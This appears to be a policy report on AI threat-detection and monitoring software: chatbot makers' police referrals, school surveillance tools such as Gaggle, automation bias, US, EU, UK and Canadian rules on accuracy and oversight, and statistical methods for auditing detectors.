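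In the self-harm process, ChatGPT also displays a notice that OpenAI may contact the friend, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. The friend is told only that self-harm came up, and doesn't see the chat. OpenAI doesn't mention a warning to the user in its account of police referrals, understandably, since a warning could give someone planning an attack time to hide a weapon. Users can appeal against a ban, but a successful appeal doesn't reverse a police visit that has already happened.

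Schools sometimes act within minutes, as staff did with the two Florida pupils who typed a threat and then deleted it. Acting that quickly could stop an attack the same day, but it leaves little time to phone a parent or ask a friend what the pupils meant.

### OpenAI's small review team

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. One worker, Sarah, used to feel as though she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI itself said in August 2025 that "a small team" reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others.

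Suppose, to use invented figures, that the software flags 10,000 conversations a day and a proper reading takes five minutes. Reading them all would take 105 people working eight-hour shifts. A review team of 20 could read about 1,900 properly and add more than 8,000 to the backlog each day, or spend just under a minute on each conversation. The company could also raise the threshold until the team could cope, but the software would then miss more of the dangerous users. Any of these choices could mean that nobody recognises a real threat in time.

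Police referrals by OpenAI have apparently grown very fast. The company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Some staff pushed for more referrals, while the company's lawyers argued for users' privacy. Rijo reports more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would make more than 800 a year, over 26 times the top of the earlier range.

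Each case may now get less attention unless the company has hired many more investigators. But the company may have investigated many cases in earlier years without referring them, in which case its workload has grown less than the number of referrals.

### Whether people correct the software or defer to it

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the system didn't report it.

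*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

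People with more experience and better information can be better at judging software's recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines an American child abuse hotline where software scored each case for risk. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when a technical fault had produced the wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could draw on the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them a basis for disagreeing with the score.

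In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments with more than 2,800 people in the Netherlands, including civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from software than the same advice from a human expert. In one of the experiments, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from software or an expert. The civil servants did not show that pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory software in the Dutch benefits system had made them more careful.

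None of these experiments used threatening messages, and reviewers of such messages may also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a correct alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who has closed 99 harmless alerts may likewise close the hundredth too quickly. The same reviewer could defer to the software when an alert looks alarming and dismiss alerts that look routine.

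The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that a human reviewer is much of a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give false reassurance about faulty software and let agencies and suppliers shift blame onto the employee who approved its output. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of review works and to get public approval before they adopt the software.

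The hotline study partly answers Green, because the hotline's staff noticed some of the errors. But it also supports his demand for evidence, since whether review works seems to depend on what reviewers know and how free they are to disagree. Gaggle advertises that a person reviews every alert, but a school can't learn from that how many false alarms the reviewers catch or how many real threats they dismiss. Lungo and Johnson write in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* that some police forces have strict policies on when technology may support or replace an officer's judgment, while others have none.

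Police can still respond to a false alert after a reviewer has correctly cancelled it. In October 2025 an AI camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of Doritos in a 17-year-old's pocket for a gun. School security staff checked the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers drew their weapons, made the boy kneel and handcuffed him. This system analysed images, but a school could just as easily lose track of a cancelled alert about a message.

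A reviewer can also doubt a threat and still report it. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found that Anthropic had filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in conversations with Claude. An employer has good reason to be cautious when its own staff are the target, but Anthropic gave the police those users' identifying information even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible.

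### The arrest of a 13-year-old in Tennessee

In August 2023, an eighth-grade girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account when they teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican", which she isn't. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's."

Gaggle's software flagged the message, and the girl was arrested that morning. Her parents allege in a lawsuit against the school system that officers took her to jail, where she was questioned and strip-searched, and that her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation. The school district did not respond to Lurye's request for comment.

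The girl's mother, Lesley Mathis, called the message "wrong" and "stupid" but said the context showed that it wasn't a threat. She blamed technology that picks out "random words" regardless of context. That is only part of the explanation, because the message names a violent act, a group and a day, and a classifier trained to find threatening wording should flag it. If the purpose was to find dangerous pupils, the flag was a false positive. The teasing just before the message would have helped a reviewer recognise this, but it is unclear whether Gaggle's reviewer saw it.

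School staff had more context, since they could read the whole chat and speak to the girl, but they had less freedom because Tennessee law made it a crime not to report a threat of mass violence at a school. Her message didn't mention a school, so staff could have argued that the duty didn't apply, but they would have risked prosecution if a court disagreed. Reporting the message was therefore the safe choice, and they could have told the police at the same time that it looked like a joke.

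The law required a report but not an arrest. Officers could have read the chat and questioned the girl with a parent present before deciding whether to hold her. A night in custody might have been justified if they had found a weapon or a plan, but Lurye's account mentions neither. The court had far more time to decide than the school or the police, and its order lasted eight weeks, while she spent one night in the cell. The court may have wanted to punish an offensive message even if it didn't believe anyone was in danger.

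Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school system had not used the product as intended, which is to help schools step in before a problem reaches the police. But the company was selling its alerts in a state where schools had to report certain threats, so it could have foreseen that some would be passed to the police. Two years later, Mathis said her daughter was doing better but was still "terrified" of meeting one of the officers who had arrested her.

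### An arrest after a Snapchat post

When a teenager joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story, no teacher or principal reviewed the message before Snapchat reported it to the FBI and officers arrested her. Lurye heard about the case from Shahar Pasch, a Florida lawyer who represented the girl. The wording of the joke isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how alarming it looked.

Snapchat had a stronger reason to report than the school in Tennessee did. The girl joked about a kind of attack that does happen, and the company couldn't call her in for a talk. Its report may have been reasonable even if the arrest was not. The officers who went to the school could have talked to her and her teachers first, and many threats must look less serious after that. If police make an arrest before asking questions, every mistake by the software or the company leads to an arrest.

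### Hospitalisations in Polk County, Florida

In Polk County, Florida, a school district with more than 100,000 pupils, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the state's Baker Act, an average of 18 a year. If each case came from a separate alert, about one alert in seven led to a hospitalisation.

These 72 cases can't all be counted as errors. Some of the pupils may have been close to suicide, and the evaluation may have saved them. Even a pupil whom doctors released quickly may have been in real danger when the alert arrived. But a hospitalisation doesn't prove that the alert was right, because police officers can start the process themselves and may prefer to be cautious. Critics cited in WUSF's *Students have been called to the office* say offhand remarks often trigger these interventions, but there is no count for Polk County.

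To judge the programme, the district would need to know how many pupils the doctors found to be at serious risk, how many were already receiving treatment, how they were doing a few months later, and whether a counsellor could have handled some of the cases without the police. It would also need to examine the more than 400 other alerts, because a counsellor may have helped some of those pupils, and the hospitalisation figure would not include them.

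Even a justified hospitalisation can do harm. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a high number of children who are examined involuntarily remember it as traumatic and damaging. His organisation campaigns on children's rights, but some independent evidence supports him. Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 young people who had been hospitalised involuntarily. Most said it had damaged their trust, and some had become unwilling to tell anyone about suicidal feelings. Interviews with 40 people can't establish how common this is. But if a pupil starts hiding such feelings after being hospitalised, the software will have less to detect in future.

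### Police visits and lasting records

A wellness check can be dangerous if the person in distress is frightened of the officers or has a weapon. In The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, which began in 2015, about one person in five had shown signs of mental illness. Those deaths followed all kinds of calls, and there are no public figures on how many, if any, began with a software alert. The deaths are still a reason to send a mental health worker when a message concerns only self-harm.

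Police contact following alerts is fairly common in American schools. In a survey for *Hidden Harms* (2022), the Center for Democracy and Technology found that 44% of teachers knew of at least one pupil at their school whom the police had contacted because of behaviour that monitoring software flagged. The survey didn't establish how many of those contacts were justified, and it counted a conversation the same as an arrest.

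A police record can last much longer than a police visit. In 2019 a Humberside Police officer visited the workplace of Harry Miller, a former policeman, after a member of the public complained about his tweets on transgender issues. The force recorded a "non-crime hate incident" against him, although he had committed no offence. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that the national guidance behind such records unlawfully interfered with freedom of expression, partly because it could discourage people from speaking. The case involved no software, but software could produce far more complaints of this kind, and each report to the police can leave a record even if officers take no other action.

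### Evidence on self-censorship

In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58% of pupils agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas online because they knew the school might be monitoring them, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. Schools may welcome some of that caution, since it could reduce insults and threats. The survey doesn't show how many pupils also avoided asking for help, and people's descriptions of their own behaviour are often inaccurate.

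Records of what people did provide stronger evidence. *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, compared visits to Wikipedia before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after the revelations. Some people were apparently avoiding lawful reading because they might be watched. The study covered adults and a famous scandal, and school software that pupils hear about once a year could have a smaller effect.

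Self-censorship also makes the software harder to evaluate. If alerts fall after a school announces its monitoring, pupils may be safer, or they may have moved their conversations to an app the school can't monitor.

### Cases in which an alert seems to have helped

A missed threat can cost far more than a wrong flag, as in Tumbler Ridge, where a user whom OpenAI had decided not to report killed eight people. Supporters of monitoring can also point to cases in which somebody did act. The evidence for them varies a great deal:

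| Case | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Florida financial analyst, reported by OpenAI | A guilty plea, a named victim, a place and a deadline | Proof that he had the guns he described |
| Brazilian farmer, reported by OpenAI | An arrest and 54 days in custody | A verdict, and ChatGPT's side of the conversation |
| Alerts in Lawrence, Kansas | Officials' claim that Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence | Details that an outsider could check |
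| North Carolina school plot, reported to the FBI | The FBI director's statement | Evidence that scoring the tip made a difference |

The Florida case is the best documented, because a court accepted the man's plea, and the referral probably protected the woman he had named.

The arrest in the Brazilian case can't prove that harm would have occurred without it, though OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an AI-written summary, credits it with the "prevention of potential harm". The authorities still had good reason to act quickly, because an eight-year-old might have been in danger.

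Most of the evidence on monitoring for suicide risk consists of stories from people who use the software. Ayer and colleagues (2023), at the research institute RAND, interviewed school staff and others about AI monitoring. Some said the software had identified pupils whom nobody had known to be at risk. These accounts are plausible, and schools can't publish details about the pupils they have helped. But the researchers found little evidence on how accurate the software is or whether it reduces suicide. A district could start to find out by introducing monitoring in some schools a year before others and comparing how many pupils needed emergency care, though suicides are too rare for one district to measure a difference.

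## Legal requirements on accuracy and human oversight

The main rules on police use of AI in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require testing and human oversight, but set no minimum accuracy that software must meet before officers act on its results. They mostly let the agency or the supplier decide what accuracy is good enough. Many threat-detection systems also fall outside these rules, either because a school or company runs them or because the software assesses messages rather than people.

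### The White House memorandum on federal AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for AI in US federal agencies. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies to adopt AI faster but to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. He gave these instructions in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, dated 3 April 2025.

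A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. This can be true even if a person approves every decision. The memorandum lists purposes that agencies must presume are high-impact. In law enforcement, these include social media monitoring, risk assessments of individuals and the detection of violent activity.

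Agencies can still use the words "principal basis" to argue that a system is not high-impact. The FBI scores tips for urgency, and if an examiner reads every tip, the bureau can argue that the examiner's reading is the basis for the next step. That argument is weaker for the social media posts that score below the FBI's threshold, because no one reads them in that system. The memorandum mentions AI that "silently declines to take an action" as a source of risk, but not in its definition of high-impact.

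ICE classes the LLM that summarises its tips as "not high-impact". This is questionable for tips in languages other than English, because translation is presumed to be high-impact when it is for an interaction that directly informs an agency's decision. An official who rejects the presumption for any use must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

The memorandum doesn't apply to state and local police, schools or companies acting on their own behalf. It exempts national security systems, and it doesn't require intelligence agencies to apply the safeguards. US law counts the FBI's intelligence elements among those agencies. The memorandum's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A federal agency could therefore avoid the safeguards by searching posts with a keyword list, which usually makes far more mistakes than an LLM.

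Before deploying software for a high-impact use, the agency must test it in a way that reflects real conditions. If the supplier won't share its code or data, the agency must test from outside, for example by submitting messages and checking the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its users and provide suitable human oversight.

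None of these steps requires a system to meet a specific error rate. An agency can support its claims about a system's benefits with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so it may not have to give a figure. It must have a plan to stop using AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level is appropriate.

Each agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard by finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them.

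### The FBI and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply.

In January 2026, the FBI was using nine high-impact systems and had not completed the required steps for any of them, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). Hansen wrote in the trade publication MeriTalk that the nine systems verify identities, match biometric data, translate languages and identify vehicles. Other parts of the Justice Department hadn't finished the steps either. The department rated 114 of its 315 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*.

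Hansen's description of the nine doesn't mention tip scoring, so the FBI probably hadn't classed its threat software as high-impact. If it hadn't, the bureau could have met the deadline in full without testing that software.

The FBI didn't name the suppliers that built eight of the nine systems. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* reports that critics want to know the error rates of the department's AI in the FBI's working conditions, and how the bureau checks whether accuracy declines over time. The FBI had told the department's inspector general that suppliers' secrecy made AI harder to adopt. M-25-21 accounts for that problem by requiring testing from outside.

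FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that their responses to the deadline varied. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Department of Energy had relabelled two uses as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, had published no update.

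By August the Justice Department still hadn't published one, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The FBI had by then approved 139 AI uses, up from the 50 it listed in January. Katie Noyes, the bureau's chief AI officer, said that a review board has each one tested in a variety of environments and that some had to go "back to the drawing board". The FBI may therefore have done some of the required work without publishing it. FedScoop doesn't mention the bureau switching off any of the nine systems, and outsiders can't tell whether it complied late or kept using them without complying.

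The department knew about such requirements well before the deadline. Its own 2024 report on AI in criminal justice described an earlier White House memorandum, from March of that year, that already required testing in real-world contexts and independent evaluation. The penalty for missing the deadline is that the agency must turn off its software, but the agency has to enforce this on itself. The budget office can demand reports. A person whom the software wrongly flags can't enforce the later memorandum, which states that it creates no rights for the public.

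### States, cities and Congress

Local rules mostly control whether an authority may monitor people, and set few requirements for how accurate the monitoring must be. California's Education Code requires a school district to notify parents and hear public comment before it starts collecting pupils' social media posts. The district may keep only information directly related to safety, and pupils can see and correct it. The law doesn't cover accounts used exclusively for education, so it probably doesn't apply to products such as Gaggle when they scan school accounts.

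An ordinance Boston adopted in 2021 lets city councillors refuse police surveillance technology they consider too intrusive or unreliable, but it doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Tennessee's law on school threats covers only what people must do once they know of a threat, however they learned of it.

The proposals to Congress closest to this subject would restrict monitoring regardless of its accuracy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) calls on Congress to bar federally funded police forces from using AI to analyze the sentiment of whole populations' online speech. This is an advocacy group's proposal, not a bill. Tying the ban to federal money would extend it to many local forces that M-25-21 doesn't cover.

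Whether such a ban would stop threat detection depends on its wording. Sentiment analysis usually means judging whether a text is positive or negative, and a classifier that looks only for threats has a narrower task. But Americans for Responsible Innovation also describes software that classifies posts as "positive, negative, or threatening". If lawmakers used that description as their definition, the ban would stop at least the police from using the kind of search that Social Sentinel sold to schools.

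Biometric Update reports that a House bill from Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert would require warrants for a broad range of government searches. A warrant normally requires evidence pointing to a particular person or place. If the bill covered public posts, police could still get a warrant to search a suspect's account, but they could hardly get one to scan strangers' posts for threats that nobody had reported.

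### What the EU's AI Act bans and what it calls high-risk

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply AI and to organisations that use it, including police forces. Since February 2025 it has banned software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. An explicit threat could be such a fact. Voyager Labs offered a product in Los Angeles that claimed to assess a person's risk to public safety from their posts and contacts. A product like that could well be illegal in the EU, because a list of online friends is not a fact directly linked to criminal activity.

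In schools and workplaces, the Act also bans software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a person's voice. A school with an aggression detector would have to rely on the Act's exception for medical or safety reasons.

"High-risk" systems fall one level below the banned ones and are legal if they meet certain requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the policing uses in this category, including assessing whether particular people will offend or reoffend, judging the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes. Software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls is also high-risk, under a separate heading.

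Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout its life. The supplier chooses the measures, tests the system and declares the results in the instructions for use. A police force would at least receive accuracy figures, which OMB memo M-25-21 doesn't guarantee to an American agency. But the supplier could report the system's recall on invented sentences and omit its precision on real posts, unless a regulator objected that the measure was irrelevant.

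Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness may not help a reviewer who has no other information to check the output against.

A supplier that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two limits applies. Each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined.

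These requirements don't apply to policing yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for policing uses as 2 December 2027. The delay covers the parts of the Act that contain the articles on accuracy and oversight, but not the bans, which remain in force.

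One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would give suppliers an agreed way to show that they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the Commission requested these standards in 2023 and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management. The rest are still in development, so a company building a threat classifier for European police has no official standard for measuring accuracy.

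### Whether a tool that scores messages is high-risk

The policing uses on the EU AI Act's high-risk list mostly involve assessing people, either by predicting whether someone will offend or by examining what their profile reveals. If a police force in the EU bought a classifier that only scored each public post for threatening language, that use would not obviously fall into either category.

The rest of the list supports the supplier's position. For emergency calls, the Act refers to evaluating and classifying the calls themselves, so its drafters knew how to cover software that sorts messages but didn't do so for policing. The list is also exhaustive, so a system that matches none of its entries isn't high-risk, however much harm it might do.

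Police rarely buy a classifier on its own. Tangles, for example, collects a person's accounts, posts and contacts on a single page. Under the European Commission's draft, linked AI systems count as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A message scorer that passes its results to a profiling tool would then be classified as high-risk along with that tool. A human reviewer between the two wouldn't change the classification, which depends on what the system is for.

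The Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and a supplier might claim this exemption for a tool that sorts posts for an officer to read. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Software that adds up the scores of everything one person has posted and ranks that person against others is evaluating the person, even if the supplier describes it as a sorting tool.

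The high-risk rules therefore probably don't cover the classifier alone, but they probably do cover most of the products police use to follow up a flag. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, and the EU's courts could interpret the Act differently.

The Act's policing entries cover private firms only when they act on behalf of the police, as a contractor does. OpenAI screens conversations under its own rules and then decides whether to tell the police, so its classifier probably falls outside these entries. The entry on prohibited behaviour by students applies only to behaviour during tests, so it does not cover Gaggle.

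### Automated decisions by British police

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK data protection rules for police decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement. The rules apply when such a decision has a seriously adverse effect on someone. The force must tell the person about the decision and allow them to challenge it and have a human reconsider it. It can delay telling them if this would obstruct an investigation, but a human must then review the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable. The rules are stricter if the software uses sensitive data, such as information about religious belief.

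An arrest after a flagged message will almost never meet this definition, because an officer decides to make it. The definition would apply only if the officer's involvement fell far short of "meaningful". An officer who clicks "approve" on 500 flags an hour is barely involved in any of them, but one who spends two minutes reading a mistranslated post probably is meaningfully involved, even though the officer can't detect the error by reading it.

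Equality law does more to make police test their software. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges understood why, but held that the secrecy didn't excuse the force from its own duty.

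The same duty applies to software that analyses messages. A British force that bought a classifier without checking how it handles dialects, or languages such as Arabic, could face a similar challenge. The court didn't say how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so a force could meet the duty by investigating a gap carefully and deciding it was justified.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

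When Jesse Van Rootselaar attacked Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, Canada had no general law on AI. A government bill that would have created one had lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. Canada's federal privacy law allowed but did not require a company to give police a user's information in an emergency that threatened someone's life, or if the company had reasonable grounds to believe a crime was about to happen.

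The promises OpenAI then made to the Canadian government concern its own criteria and its contacts with the police. Other chatbot makers didn't sign them. The promises include no target for how many dangerous users OpenAI should find and no limit on how many harmless ones it may report.

A law that made reporting compulsory would apply to every company, but it could make reports less accurate. If it punished only failures to report, companies would have the same reason to report harmless messages as Tennessee's schools had before the state limited the reporting duty to credible threats. A Canadian law could reduce this problem by defining what companies must report and protecting staff who reasonably decide that a message isn't a threat. But a definition can also exclude dangerous users. The one OpenAI's staff applied in June 2025 excluded a user who went on to kill eight people.

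### The argument over fixed accuracy thresholds

A minimum accuracy set in law before testing would make it much harder for an agency to excuse bad software, and it would be easy to check whether the software met it. If the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, the agency or supplier can look at the results first and then argue that they are good enough. Even if the FBI had completed every form by April 2026, the public might have learned that a test took place but not how many mistakes the software made.

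The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Suppose the law required 95% accuracy, meaning the share of all messages that software sorts correctly. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would pass everywhere:

| Share of messages that are threats | Accuracy | Precision | Accuracy of software that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98.1% | 91% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 8% | 99.9% |
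| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 0.09% | 99.999% |

When threats are rare, the classifier meets the standard even though nearly all its flags are wrong, and software that never flags anything would score higher.

If the law set a minimum only for precision, the share of flagged messages that are real threats, an operator could meet it by raising the threshold until the software missed most threats. The law would therefore also need a minimum for recall, the share of threats that the software finds, which takes a lot of work to measure. To be 95% confident that software finds at least 90% of threats, a tester needs a sample of at least 29 threats, and with only 29 the software must find every one. If one message in 10,000 is a threat, people would have to read about 290,000 messages to collect that sample. Testers could use threats from past cases instead, but that sample would leave out threats that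 nobody noticed.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose the law allowed a false-positive rate of 5%, and one harmless message in ten was in a dialect that the software often misread. The software could wrongly flag 20% of those messages and 3% of the other harmless ones, and still pass with an average of 4.7%. A separate limit for each group would prevent this, but the tester would need enough messages from every group and a lawful way to identify which group each message came from.

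The right minimum precision also depends on what happens after the software flags someone. A precision of 10% may be good enough for an analyst's review but would be indefensible for arrests. A single minimum for both uses would either stop analysts from using helpful software or allow the police to arrest nine harmless people for each dangerous one.

These are good reasons to reject one number for all software, but an agency could still set its own limits before it deploys a system, with separate figures for each kind of message and each response, from an analyst's reading to a police visit. M-25-21 already requires an agency to stop using a high-impact system that fails to comply. If missing the agency's own limits counted as a failure, it would have a definite standard to meet. The agency might choose lenient limits, but an official would have to sign a document stating, for example, that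 it was acceptable for nine out of ten police visits to be unnecessary.

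## Audits, disclosure and remedies for people wrongly flagged

An agency that sets its own error limits has to measure errors once the software is in use. The log of alerts isn't enough, because it omits threats the software missed. People who were wrongly flagged need many of the same records to challenge what happened to them. Students in Lawrence, Kansas, had to go to court to get their records.

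### How to audit a detector in use

The operator has to keep a record of every alert, including the ones staff dismissed. Each record needs the message and the conversation around it, the score, the threshold and software version then in use, the reviewer's decision, and whatever the police later found. Without the software version, nobody can tell whether a rise in false alarms came from a supplier's update or from a change in what people wrote.

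People who work for neither the supplier nor the operator then label a random sample of the flagged messages. They shouldn't see the score or the original decision, since either could influence them. It helps to ask them separately whether the wording is threatening and whether the message justified a call to the police, because the answers can differ, as they did for Paul Chambers's tweet.

Suppose software screens a million messages, 100 of which are threats, and flags 5,000, including 80 of the threats. If auditors label 500 of the flags, they should find about eight threats. They could then say with 95% confidence that precision, the share of flagged messages that are threats, is between about 0.7% and 3%, which is exact enough for most decisions.

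Missed threats are much harder to count. The other 20 threats are among 995,000 unflagged messages, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain none of them about four times out of five. Even if the software had missed all 100 threats, a sample of that size would contain only about one.

Auditors who find no missed threats in a sample of unflagged messages can still set an upper limit on how common they are. If a share p of the unflagged messages are threats, the chance of finding none in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after reading n messages without finding a threat, auditors can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the "rule of three".

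The auditors found no threats in a sample of 10,000 unflagged messages, so they could be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of the 995,000 unflagged messages, or about 300, were threats. The software had found 80 threats, so the auditors could say only that its recall, the share of all threats it found, was at least 21%. To show a recall of at least 80%, they would have had to read about 150,000 unflagged messages without finding a threat.

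Auditors can learn more from the same amount of reading if they concentrate on messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses should be most common. Suppose that 15 of the 20 missed threats are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages:

| Unflagged messages | Number | Threats among them | Messages read | Threats the auditors should find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 15 | 2,000 | 6 |
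| All the others | 990,000 | 5 | 8,000 | 0.04 |

The auditors read two-fifths of the higher-scoring group, so six threats found there would imply about 15 in the whole group. If they find none in their sample of the larger, lower-scoring group, that group could still contain up to about 370 by the rule of three. Those would be threats the software scored as clearly harmless, such as the Chicago gang member's post about smoking "Jay".

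To look for such misses, auditors can send test threats through the system from dummy accounts, or check whether the software flagged threats that came to light in another way, such as when a pupil told a teacher. Both methods let auditors avoid reading thousands of private messages from people who aren't under suspicion. However, test messages may be easier to detect than real ones, and reported threats may not be typical of unreported ones.

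### The Homeland Security inspector general's audit

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has an Office of Inspector General (OIG) that examines its programmes independently. The OIG's *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017) reviewed three pilots that searched the social media accounts of people applying for visas and other immigration benefits. The department was looking for links to terrorism and other damaging information, not only threats, and planned to expand the screening based on the pilots.

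Officials running the pilot that began in December 2015 wanted to know whether an automated search could find useful information, but never defined what would count as success. In April 2016 they began trying a tool from DARPA, a military research agency. They decided that manual searches worked better because the accounts the tool found didn't always belong to the applicant, but they had set no benchmark for how confident a match had to be. ICE listed things to measure in its own pilot but had no plan for using the measurements to judge whether the pilot worked.

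The inspectors found that the department had not prepared to judge an error rate, and they didn't calculate one themselves. They included counts of the accounts that officials had found, but the public version of the report withholds those for the DARPA tool, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2017). The department accepted the criticism and said it was developing benchmarks. The inspectors kept their recommendation open until the department could show them written standards.

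### New York's audit of gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire, not speech, but an audit of it offers a useful model. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, completed in 2024, compared the alerts with what officers found at the scene. In June 2023 the police responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 shootings, or 13%. They found nothing to confirm 771 alerts and judged 47 unfounded, for example because someone had set off firecrackers. In the months the auditors sampled, between 8% and 20% of alerts led to a confirmed shooting.

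The police department's contract measured the system differently:

performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a rating of 78%. The formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun. If 20% of those alerts were real shootings, the best rate in the auditors' sample, the system detected 21 of 51 shootings, or 41%. If the company had sent twice as many alerts without detecting any more shootings, its rating would have risen to nearly 88%.

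The police objected that officers may confirm a shooting after they leave the scene, so the 13% is better read as a minimum, though the department doesn't track how often this happens. The police also said that the alerts get officers to victims faster, and the auditors found that officers arrived 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner after alerts than after emergency calls about outdoor gunfire. According to Smart Cities Dive, the supplier argued that the audit used the wrong measures. Brad Lander, the New York City comptroller, later refused to register a renewal of the contract, as he announced in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. He argued that the extension broke the city's procurement rules.

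Auditors of a threat detector could also match alerts to outcomes, use reports from the public to find missed threats, and add up the hours that officers spend on false alarms (427 in New York that June). They should check whether the supplier's contract measures success in a way that rewards extra alerts. But matching alerts to outcomes would confirm fewer alerts about threats than about gunshots, because a gunshot often leaves a casing or a witness, while a threat may leave no evidence beyond the words.

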